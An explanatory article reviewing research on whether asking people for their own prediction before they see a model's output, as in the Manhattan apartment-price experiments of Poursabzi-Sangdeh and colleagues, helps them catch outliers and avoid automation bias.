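# Asking people for their own prediction before showing a model's output: does it help them catch unusual cases?

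## What does it mean to predict first, and what is it meant to prevent?

In a predict-first format, a person studies a case and records an answer before seeing a statistical model's answer, and may then revise. In the alternative, the model's answer appears with the facts of the case from the start. Researchers have proposed predicting first to keep people from accepting a model's wrong answer and from overlooking an unusual case that the model handles badly. These two failings are easy to confuse, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

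A one-bedroom apartment on the Upper West Side of New York has three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Someone has to estimate its sale price with the help of a linear regression, a model that starts with a constant and adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, here $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. The model does well across the neighbourhood, accounting for 82% of the variation in prices. But for this apartment it adds $700,000 for the two bathrooms beyond the first, which the occupants of a single bedroom would hardly need. The model output, the price the formula returns, is therefore much too high.

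Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues made up this apartment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, formally published in 2021) to see whether people would correct the mistake. Based on their experiments, they suggested that practitioners make their own prediction before seeing the model's, which might push them to inspect the details of each case and notice the unusual ones. They proposed this as an idea for later research to test.

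The one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment is an outlier, an input with an unusual combination of features. A model that does well on ordinary cases may err badly on such an input. No single feature has to be strange, since many apartments have one bedroom and some have three bathrooms. An out-of-distribution input, by contrast, comes from a different population than the model's training data, as a farmhouse in Ohio would if someone ran it through this Manhattan formula. A person who has learned that the model is usually right can miss either kind. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, describes how a busy clinician could stop considering alternatives after a reliable system, given an unfamiliar input, returns a confident but mistaken prediction of low cancer risk.

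### Leaning on the model

Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these errors, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust is a separate matter, since people can follow a system they don't much trust. Anchoring is one way this can happen. A number people have already seen can influence their later judgement, even if they think the number is absurd. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected anchoring when people who had the model's help priced the unusual apartments higher than people who had no model.

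Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The term comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied flight automation in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which automated cues are a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite other evidence, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not detect it.

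*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation conflicted with the gauges, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

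Both errors can occur with the three-bathroom apartment. A person commits an error of commission by adopting the inflated price, or an error of omission by not noticing the layout because no warning drew attention to it. Predicting first is mostly meant to reduce errors of omission, though a format could reduce errors of commission without doing so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. One of its main pieces of evidence is a large experiment in which people checked values that an AI had supposedly extracted from documents.

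In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table, they gave a value for a particular year and category of emissions, said it came from an AI, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the values by hand to control where the errors fell. Each worker saw ten tables. The first three values were either all correct or all incorrect, to create an early impression. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were incorrect. Some workers, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.

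Workers who had to type a correction let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values, so their accuracy did not suffer. In the raw comparison, it was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, and regressions that controlled for workers' characteristics found no difference. Neither the early impression nor a bonus for the most accurate tenth made a meaningful difference. Bengio and colleagues report only the errors that got through. The full result looks more like a general tendency to accept values when rejecting them takes work, which is still a worry wherever a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

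The typing requirement meant extra work only for people who disagreed with the output. In a predict-first format, everyone has to make a prediction before they know whether they will disagree, so they already have an alternative when the output appears.

Professional experience reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions came from a simulated system, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong by design, so the study is much better evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist than of how often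 this happens in a clinic.

### Five orders of events

Studies of the problem differ in what the person sees and when. With the apartment as the case, the main formats run as follows.

| Format | What the person sees and does, in order |
|---|---|
| Concurrent (one-step) | Sees the apartment and the model's price together; gives a price |
| Predict-first (sequential, two-step) | Sees the apartment alone; records a price; sees the model's price; keeps or revises the recorded price |
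| Simulating the model | Sees the apartment; guesses what price the model will return; sees the model's price; gives a price |
| Advice on demand | Sees the apartment and a button; asks for the model's price or does without it; gives a price |
| Conditional display | Sees the apartment alone; records a price; sees the model's price only if the two differ by more than a set margin; keeps or revises the recorded price |

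Predicting first differs from simulating the model because the person guesses the true price rather than the model's output. Both involve committing to a number before the output appears, but only guessing the true price calls for thinking about what a buyer would want. Someone who knows that the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom can simulate it perfectly for the three-bathroom apartment without considering whether a buyer would want three bathrooms.

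When advice is available on demand, users choose whether to predict first. Someone who requests it immediately is effectively using the concurrent format, while someone who forms a view before requesting it has predicted first, though without recording the prediction. Designers call an interface step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice a cognitive forcing function. Examples include requiring a first answer and delaying the output.

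### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is deviation, the distance |*m* − *u*| between the model's output *m* and the person's final answer *u*. A small deviation is desirable on ordinary apartments, where people would have done better, on average, to adopt the model's price, but a large one is desirable on the three-bathroom apartment.

Deviation does not reveal whether the model changed anyone's mind. For that, researchers use weight of advice, which needs a first answer *u*₁, given before the person sees the output, and a final answer *u*₂:

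weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Suppose the model's price is $1.5 million. Before seeing it, Anna predicts $900,000, and afterward she moves to $1.2 million. She has covered $300,000 of a $600,000 gap, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Ben predicts $1.2 million and doesn't change it, so his weight of advice is 0. Both end with the same deviation, $300,000, although only Anna changed her estimate after seeing the model's price.

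If a third person's first answer is exactly $1.5 million, then *u*₁ = *m* and the formula divides by zero. Because the first answer already matches the model's, the final answer cannot show how much the person would have yielded to the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out and averaged over the rest. The absolute values also remove the direction of the change, so a person who starts $100,000 below the model's price and moves another $100,000 away from it scores 1, the same as someone who adopts the model's price.

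When answers are either right or wrong, it helps to measure people's accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Overall accuracy can hide both. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every output also scores 90% but catches none of the errors.

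Even the split figures mix influence with coincidence. Raees and Papangelis sort decisions into eight kinds, by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends with a wrong answer counts as over-reliant under the simple definition, though the advice may have changed nothing. Researchers need a recorded first answer to spot such cases, which is why the predict-first format has become usual in the field. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 asked for an answer before the advice and four used a concurrent format (two did both). A study that puts everybody through the same sequence can compare explanations or types of advice, but it cannot show whether answering first helps, because it has no other sequence to compare with. A study that does compare the two formats has to use final answers, because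 weight of advice cannot be calculated for the concurrent group, which has no *u*₁.

### Rejecting an output without noticing anything

Three people might all price the apartment well below the model's estimate. One sees that it has three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and reasons that the extra bathrooms add little. Another distrusts computers and takes a fifth off every price the model gives. The third looks only at the square footage, guesses low and keeps that guess. All three avoid over-reliance, and they may deviate from the model by the same amount, but only the first has noticed the outlier. The second can be identified from ordinary apartments, where her discount makes her prices worse, but the third is harder to identify.

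In the emissions experiment, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The sceptics among them caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the correct values. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. Some of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from a general reluctance to accept values rather than a better ability to spot wrong ones.

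Whether people caught an error also depended on what they needed to notice it. Beck and colleagues found that workers corrected 82% of values with slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. Both kinds of error can be found by looking carefully at the table. Workers corrected 31% of values that resulted from a misapplied definition. The three-bathroom apartment seems closer to this last kind, because nothing on the screen contradicts the model's price and a person has to bring some idea of what makes a home valuable.

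Skitka has more direct evidence that one outcome can improve without the other. In a later experiment with 144 students, explicit training about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission (following the aid's wrong instructions) from 3.84 out of six under the usual instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission (missing what the aid failed to mention).

A person may also notice the odd layout but accept the model's price, assuming that the model has allowed for the layout. A study that looked only at final answers would count this as a failure to correct the model, even though the person had noticed what a predict-first format is supposed to reveal. Researchers could ask people whether anything about the case struck them as unusual, but none of the objective measures that Raees and Papangelis collected includes that question.

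## What did the apartment-price experiments find?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to learn whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. The idea that predicting first might help came up only when one experiment, in which participants priced every apartment before hearing of a model, gave a different result from the two before it. The experiments show that a model can move people's estimates towards a bad price for an unusual apartment, and that a written warning reduces this effect. The evidence that predicting first also reduces it is much weaker, because none of the experiments compared people who predicted first with people who didn't.

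The researchers pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses publicly before collecting data. All participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each could take part in only one of the four experiments.

### The price of a third bathroom

Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment: its bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and from a school. The simpler version of the model used only two of them:

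price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The last term is the model's constant, or intercept. For the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the researchers call apartment 12, the sum is

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

and participants saw this rounded to $1.5 million. With a single bathroom, the same apartment would come out at $816,000.

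The bathroom coefficient is so large because bathrooms usually come with other things buyers pay for. In the experiments, every ordinary apartment with two bathrooms had two or three bedrooms. A formula that only adds can't make the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give this as the reason for the mistake. Their other version of the model used all eight features, including bedrooms, but it also only added them up. It predicted $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million.

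The researchers made the two versions' predictions match by giving both the same intercept and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and then picking apartments for which the rounded prices agreed. This let them show people more or less of the model without changing the predicted price.

The researchers invented apartment 12, so it has no sale price, and nobody can say exactly how far off $1.5 million is. Apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and 750 square feet, gives some idea. The two-feature formula priced it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000. Another one-bedroom of the same size, with one bathroom, sold for $849,000, very close to the formula's $840,000. The formula added $350,000 for the second bathroom, but the two-bathroom apartment sold for $200,000 less than the other.

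### Experiments 1 and 2: guessing the model's price first

In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants priced apartments without a model. The researchers randomly assigned the other 998 to four versions of the model, about 250 to each. The model used either two or eight features, and it was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box, with arrows showing only which features went in.

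People who were given a model began with ten training apartments. For each one, they saw the model's predicted price, gave their own prediction, and then learned the actual sale price. None of these apartments had surplus bathrooms, so the training gave people no reason to doubt the model's predictions for apartments that did.

Participants then saw twelve new apartments without being told the sale prices. This time they looked at each apartment and the model, guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. They also rated their confidence at each step. The ten ordinary apartments came first, in random order. Apartments 11 and 12 always came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

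On the ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model were by far the best at predicting its output. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, against $206,000 to $261,000 for the other versions. They didn't follow the model more closely, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to. In all four groups, final prices differed from the model's by between $144,000 and $164,000. In the planned comparison of the clear two-feature and black-box eight-feature versions, the difference was not significant (p = 0.5), meaning that one at least that large would occur by chance about half the time if the version had no effect.

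Having a model did reduce people's average error against the sale price, from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000. They would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. The two-feature formula was off by about $178,000 on average, based on the errors listed in the appendix.

For apartment 11, having a model worsened people's predictions instead of improving them. People with a model came closer to the sale price than the model did, but people without one came closer still (p < 0.001). This is the clearest evidence of harm in the series, because the apartment had a real sale price and participants were randomly assigned to have a model or not. People who could see the model's coefficients had larger errors than people with a black-box model (p < 0.001).

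For apartment 12, too, a clear model was less helpful than a black box. People with a clear model deviated less from its price than people with a black box (p = 0.003). With two features, people's average price was $1.48 million with the clear model, almost exactly the model's own price, and $1.36 million with the black box. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. The researchers had expected the opposite, since someone who can see that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom seems best placed to object.

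The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. The researchers treated a large absolute deviation from the model's price as a sign that someone had detected and corrected the model's mistake. By that measure, someone who raised the price of apartment 12 to $1.7 million would get as much credit as someone who lowered it to $1.3 million. On apartment 11, people with clear and black-box models did not differ significantly in absolute deviation (p = 0.24), although they clearly differed in error, the distance from the sale price. Some people must have gone above the model's price or below the sale price. If everyone had stayed between the two, each dollar further from the model's price would have been a dollar closer to the sale price, and both measures would have shown the same difference.

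The same thing happened with apartment 12. Averaged over the two-feature and eight-feature versions, people with a clear model priced it about $125,000 higher than people with a black box, but the variance tables in the appendix imply that their absolute deviations were only about $37,000 smaller. This gap is possible only if people with a clear model overshot $1.5 million more often, or by more. Average prices are the better guide here because they show the direction of the change.

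The second experiment tested whether New York's extreme prices had skewed people's answers. The researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, to bring them near the US median, and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. This time they predicted in advance that a clear model would make people worse at correcting the outlier, and it did. The model now priced apartment 12 at $150,000. People's estimates averaged $146,000 with the clear two-feature model and $136,000 with the clear eight-feature model, compared with $132,000 and $122,000 with the black-box versions. People deviated significantly less from the clear models than from the black boxes (p < 0.001). On apartment 11, people without a model again had smaller errors than people with one.

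In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the black-box eight-feature model had in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference was not significant in the second experiment. People with the clear model did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments in either experiment.

### Experiment 3: pricing everything before hearing of a model

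The researchers ran the third experiment because deviation might have failed to detect that people followed a simple, clear model more closely. Weight of advice might detect this better, but it requires a first answer from each person, so they asked people for their own price instead of a guess at the model's output.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first ran a small pilot using the usual predict-first format. Participants priced an apartment, saw the model and its price, revised their answer, and went on to the next apartment. People with the clear two-feature model gave first prices that were closer to the model's than other participants' were (p < 0.001), even though they had not yet seen its price for that apartment. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the two coefficients from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones.

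The researchers called this an interesting potential benefit of simple, clear models. It may well be one for ordinary apartments, but it is a problem for outliers. Someone who has learned to count $350,000 per bathroom will price apartment 12 far too high before seeing the model's prediction, and will then see a similar price from the model. The first answer is supposed to be an independent check, but in the pilot it was already becoming less independent after a handful of apartments. People who use the same model at work every day would have far more opportunity to learn how it makes predictions.

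The researchers recruited 1,000 people and dropped one who reported technical trouble. Participants first trained on three apartments, with sale prices but no model, and then priced all twelve test apartments in random order. The researchers didn't mention the model until participants had given all these prices, so that it could not influence them. Participants then went through the twelve apartments again, with apartments 11 and 12 last. For each one, they saw their first price and the model's, and gave a final price. One group saw the output of the black-box eight-feature model labeled "Human Expert".

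People moved a little more than halfway towards the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both clear versions, 0.55 for the black box with two features, 0.60 for the black box with eight, and 0.61 for the supposed expert. The researchers had planned to compare the clear two-feature version with the black-box eight-feature one, and found no significant difference (p = 0.2). The "Human Expert" label made no significant difference either. But across all four versions of the model, people gave clear models more weight than black boxes (p = 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report this result in an appendix table but do not discuss it. It suggests that showing the coefficients made the model somewhat more persuasive on ordinary apartments.

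On the two odd apartments, deviations from the model no longer differed significantly between clear models and black boxes (p = 0.34 for apartment 11 and p = 0.85 for apartment 12). This was not just because the test was weaker. By the same calculation from the variance tables, the difference in absolute deviation on apartment 12 fell from about $37,000 in the first experiment to about $3,000 in this one.

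On apartment 12, people's deviations now differed instead by whether the model used two features or eight (p = 0.001), with an implied difference of about $43,000. The researchers don't discuss this either, and they later left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment, saying the number of features seemed to have no strong effect on whether people corrected mistakes. The difference may mean little, but it is larger than the clear-versus-black-box difference that prompted the search for an explanation. It also shows how much this series of experiments depends on answers about a single apartment.

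### Two conjectures

A clear model made people worse at correcting the outlier in the first two experiments but not in the third. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for this difference, and both could apply.

One possible explanation is information overload. A clear model fills the screen with numbers, and people reading them may not notice that the apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers mean overload of visual attention, in which people miss some items on a display, rather than strain on working memory. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment on a screen without the model, which may have led them to pay more attention to the apartment's features.

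The other is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price with their own guess at the model's output still on the screen. People who had simulated the clear two-feature model well therefore saw a figure close to $1.5 million, while people with a black box had guessed lower and saw a lower figure. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the person's own first price, which could not depend on the version of the model.

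The researchers believe that people with a black box guessed low because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. If so, those guesses are the closest thing in the experiments to direct evidence that anyone noticed the layout. But someone who hadn't noticed it could also have guessed low because they didn't know the model added $350,000 for each bathroom.

### Experiment 4: a warning in red

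To test their explanation, the researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's output and showed some of them a warning. They used only the two-feature model and randomly divided 800 new participants into four groups of about 200, who saw either a clear or a black-box model, with or without the warning. After five training apartments, participants priced five ordinary apartments and then three more. The last three included apartment 12 and an even stranger made-up apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.1 million. An ordinary one-bedroom came between these two. People saw the model's price, rated their confidence in it and then gave their own price.

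The warning groups saw a red notice above each of the two odd apartments that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Below it they saw a request, also in red, to take this into account when making predictions.

People who saw the warning priced both apartments further below the model's inflated predictions than people who didn't (p < 0.001 for each). This time the researchers recorded whether each price was above or below the model's, as well as how far away it was, so a change in the wrong direction did not count as a correction. People with a clear model again stayed closer to its predictions than people with a black box when they saw no warning (p < 0.001 for each apartment), but the difference was not significant among people who saw the warning.

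Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these average final prices for apartment 12. The second experiment's prices are on a scale one-tenth as large.

| Version of the model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4, no warning | Experiment 4, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $1.48 million | $146,000 | $1.43 million | $1.27 million |
| Clear, eight features | $1.38 million | $136,000 | not used | not used |
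| Black box, two features | $1.36 million | $132,000 | $1.32 million | $1.27 million |
| Black box, eight features | $1.25 million | $122,000 | not used | not used |
| *The model's own price* | *$1.5 million* | *$150,000* | *$1.5 million* | *$1.5 million* |

For the 350-square-foot apartment, the averages without a warning were $1.03 million with the clear model and $920,000 with the black box. With the warning, they were $890,000 and $840,000. The warning roughly halved the gap for this apartment and eliminated it for the other.

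Even participants who had read the warning probably valued apartment 12 too highly, at $1.27 million on average. Three ordinary one-bedrooms in the experiments, with one bathroom and between 750 and 925 square feet, sold for less, at $849,000, $925,000 and $1.17 million, and apartment 11 suggests that extra bathrooms add little value.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the results support their explanation, and the results fit the part about attention fairly well. Many people evidently knew enough to lower the price once the warning pointed out the layout, so without it they had either missed the layout or not thought it mattered. But the warning also asked people to adjust their predictions, and some may have done so only because it asked them to. It also never appeared on an ordinary apartment, so the experiment cannot show whether a false alarm would lead people to lower a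 price that was already reasonable.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker. If people with a clear model had kept their prices high because they could see their own accurate simulation of the model, removing the simulation should have shrunk the gap between the clear and black-box groups. For the two-feature model, the difference in average price was $120,000 in the first experiment, with the simulation, and $110,000 in the fourth, without it. Comparisons between separate experiments are shaky, but these numbers suggest that seeing the simulation explains little of the gap. The researchers write that they had removed the potential for anchoring, but this is an overstatement, because participants still saw the model's price, the most obvious anchor, before giving their own.

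The results for apartment 12 are also hard to explain by information overload. The clear eight-feature version showed the most numbers, and the researchers point out that in the first two experiments, the people who used it were worst at simulating the model, followed it least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors on them. (The differences in error were small, at most about $16,000 on an average price of $1.2 million.) If too many numbers kept people from noticing an odd layout, this group should also have done worst on apartment 12. Instead, they did better than people with the clear two-feature version and about as well as people with the two-feature black box.

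People may find a short sum convincing because they can check it. Someone who can see that three bathrooms and 726 square feet add up to $1.5 million might feel that the price is justified, with more reason than someone shown eight coefficients or none. People gave more weight to clear models in the third experiment, which would fit this explanation, but none of the four experiments tested it. The researchers acknowledge that they collected no evidence about how participants reasoned, and they recommend interviews and think-aloud studies.

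### From a vanished gap to a suggestion

The published paper ends with three proposals for designers. They could warn people when a case may be an outlier, perhaps with a second model trained to detect such cases. They could hide the model's internals until the user asks for them. Finally, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that "it may be prudent to ask people for their own predictions" before showing them the model's output, or before they know anything about the model. This could encourage people to inspect each case carefully, "making them more likely to notice any unusual feature values". The researchers leave testing all three proposals to future research.

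The three proposals are worded with suitable caution, and they do not have equal support. The warning had just worked in a randomised experiment, but the experimenters already knew which apartments were unusual. Hiding the model's internals had indirect support from three experiments, in which people who couldn't see the internals corrected the model's prediction for the outlier more than people who could. Support for predicting first came from the third experiment and a 2017 study by Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, which found that asking people for predictions and then giving them feedback helped them remember and understand data. That study makes the idea more plausible, but remembering data is quite different from catching a model's mistake.

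The third experiment cannot carry much weight here, because it differed from the others in several ways at once.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten apartments, with the model's prices | Three apartments, no model | Five apartments, with the model's prices |
| Task before seeing the model's price | Guess what the model will return | Price all twelve apartments, unaware of any model | None |
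| Earlier answer on screen at the final price | The guess at the model's output | The person's own first price | None |
| Times each test apartment appears | Once | Twice | Once |
| Clear models worse than black boxes on apartment 12? | Yes | No | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Any of these differences might explain why the gap disappeared. Participants in the third experiment had not watched the model perform during a training phase, so they may have been more willing to overrule it. They also looked at apartment 12 twice, and a second look might help regardless of what they were asked the first time. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to experiments, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways.

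The third experiment also showed only that people with clear models did no worse than people with black boxes, not that either group did well. In the first experiment, the averages for apartment 12 were about $1.43 million with a clear model and $1.31 million with a black box. Predicting first could have closed that gap by bringing both averages to $1.31 million, which would mean that people with a clear model had improved. But the gap would also have closed if both averages had ended up at $1.43 million because people with a black box had got worse.

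Average final prices from the third experiment would distinguish these possibilities, at least roughly, but the paper gives no figures for them. Its appendix marks the average first and final prices on histograms for each apartment, but the statistical tests compare versions of the model only within the experiment. In the earlier manuscript, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that people with clear models were better at correcting the mistakes than in the previous two experiments. In the published version, they claim only that people with clear models were no worse than people with black boxes. They have put their data and code online, so anyone can calculate the missing averages.

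A lower average would not show what had lowered it. To find out, researchers would have to use one version of the model, randomly assign people either to price each apartment before seeing the output or to see the apartment and output together, and then compare final prices on the outliers. They would also need more kinds of outlier, because every odd apartment in this series was a one-bedroom with too many bathrooms, so the experiments tested only one flaw in one formula.

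Researchers running such a test also have to decide what people should predict. In the first two experiments, participants committed to a guess at the model's output before seeing it, and those with a clear model still did badly on apartment 12. To work out the clear two-feature model's output, they had to see on the screen that the apartment had three bathrooms and multiply that number by $350,000. At least some of them must therefore have looked at the feature that made the apartment strange, but the task did not require them to consider what the apartment was worth to a buyer.

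## How could answering first help someone notice an odd case?

Suppose Anna prices the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment at $900,000 before she sees the model's price of $1.5 million. Answering first could improve her final price in four ways, only two of which involve noticing anything odd.

To name a price first, she has to look at the apartment's features, and she may notice that they don't belong together. The model's output isn't on the screen yet, so it can't pull her estimate upward. When it does appear, the $600,000 gap between her price and the model's may alert her and send her back to the listing. She may also anchor on her own $900,000 estimate and stay near it whatever the model's price is.

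| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Inspection | People can name what is odd about the case. The benefit is concentrated on outliers, and studying the case closely without giving an answer helps too. |
| No output to anchor on | First answers resemble those of people who have no model. Final answers are less drawn to the model's output on every case, odd or not. |
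| The gap as an alarm | People recheck the case, or give the model less weight, when the two answers are far apart. Nothing happens when the answers agree. |
| The first answer as an anchor | Final answers stay near first answers on ordinary cases and outliers alike, especially if the first answer stays on the screen. |

Answering first won't alert Anna to an odd case if she has learned the model's coefficients, as people in the pilot for the third apartment experiment seem to have done. There will be no gap between her prediction and the model's, and she may even take the agreement as confirmation. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a theory of when AI advice impairs decisions.

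### Advice from other people

Psychologists were studying the order of advice and answer long before AI advice was common. In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) looked at judges, the people responsible for the final answer, who answered either before or after receiving advisers' opinions. In the usual version of this set-up, which Treffenstädt (2017) describes in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, judges answer before they see the advice, so much of what psychologists know about taking advice comes from people who had already answered.

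The best-known finding from studies of advice taking is that people give advice too little weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. People discounted advice in favour of their own opinions. They also formed views of their advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

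*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes one such study. Thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own guess and another student's earlier guess, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. The other students' guesses were about as accurate as their own, and Yaniv calculated that the best weights on those guesses would have averaged 0.44, where 0 means ignoring the other guess and 1 means adopting it. The students' actual weights averaged 0.27. Even that limited use of the advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45.

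Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. A clear model differs from such an adviser because the screen shows how it reaches its prediction.

A simpler explanation is that the first answer acts as an anchor, though Treffenstädt notes that studies comparing the explanations have found less support for it. Still, keeping the first answer in view seems to matter. Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, asked people to estimate the populations of several countries, showed them figures for some of them, and then asked for new estimates. People were more likely to reject the figures when they could see their earlier estimates. In the third apartment experiment, people could also see their first price when they gave their final one.

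Even so, every group in that experiment had an average weight of advice above 0.5, while Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3. Lack of knowledge may explain some of the difference, since most online workers have little reason to trust their own sense of Manhattan prices. In Yaniv's study, the less accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.33, and the more accurate half gave it 0.20.

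### Does a large gap raise an alarm?

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) is the closest older test of predicting first. It reports five studies that varied whether people made their own estimate before seeing advice. In two of them, people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs, according to *Some Advice on Advice*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science.

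In one experiment with 605 participants, half guessed from a photograph, then saw advice and could revise their guess. The other half saw the advice before the photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group. People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it, and fewer of their answers were close to it. Rader and colleagues call this a push-away effect.

The other study had 1,232 participants and included bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw the bad number first anchored on it and became less accurate. People who guessed first were less influenced by it and didn't move away from the good advice either, so they were the more accurate group. Both orders led to more accurate answers than no advice.

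People trusted and followed advice that was close to their own guess, and tended to ignore advice that was very different. This pattern fits the idea that a large difference acts as an alarm better than it fits mere stubbornness, which would make people resist good advice as well as bad.

This may not carry over to the apartment. Most people can see that a man of 40 is not 20, but $1.5 million is a plausible price in Manhattan. The advice-first group also saw the number before the photograph, which may make it a stronger anchor than a model's output shown alongside the apartment in the concurrent format.

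In another of the five studies, people who received advice first were more likely to search for additional cues than people who answered first, which seems to count against the inspection explanation. Perhaps those who answered first had already looked at everything they wanted to see. But answering may also make people feel they have finished with a case, when a designer would want them to keep examining it.

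Yaniv tested the effect of distance by generating advice at set distances from each person's own guess. The more knowledgeable half of his participants gave a weight of 0.31 to advice 15 to 20 years away, and 0.23 to advice 70 to 75 years away. The weight fell with distance, as it would if a large gap made people more suspicious of the advice, but only slightly. The more distant advice still moved their guesses by about 17 years, compared with five or six for the nearer advice. In an earlier study in the same paper, which used other students' real guesses as advice, the less knowledgeable half showed no steady decline, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49 as the distance grew.

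So a gap between people's first answer and the model's can make them suspicious and still move them further from that answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found something similar when 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then ranked them again. People who started further from the AI's ranking judged its advice less correct but still moved more towards it, partly because they had further to go.

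### Halfway to the wrong price

If *w* is the weight of advice and a person ends somewhere between the two answers, then

final answer = (1 − *w*) × first answer + *w* × model's output

If Anna gives the model a weight of 0.5, her final price is the average of her $900,000 estimate and the model's $1.5 million, or $1.2 million. If a fair price is $850,000, her first estimate was $50,000 too high and her final price is $350,000 too high. With Yaniv's average weight of 0.27, her final price would still be $1,062,000. To finish within $100,000 of the fair price, she could give the model a weight of at most 1/12.

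The same habit of averaging works well for an ordinary apartment. If Anna's first estimate is $900,000, the model's is $1.2 million, and the apartment sells for $1.1 million, averaging gives her $1.05 million, which is closer to the sale price than either estimate.

Someone else might see the three-bathroom apartment and the model's price together and settle on $1.4 million. Anna's price is $200,000 better, and a researcher could fairly conclude that predicting first reduced over-reliance. But Anna may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual, because she could have reached her price by applying the same rule she uses for every apartment.

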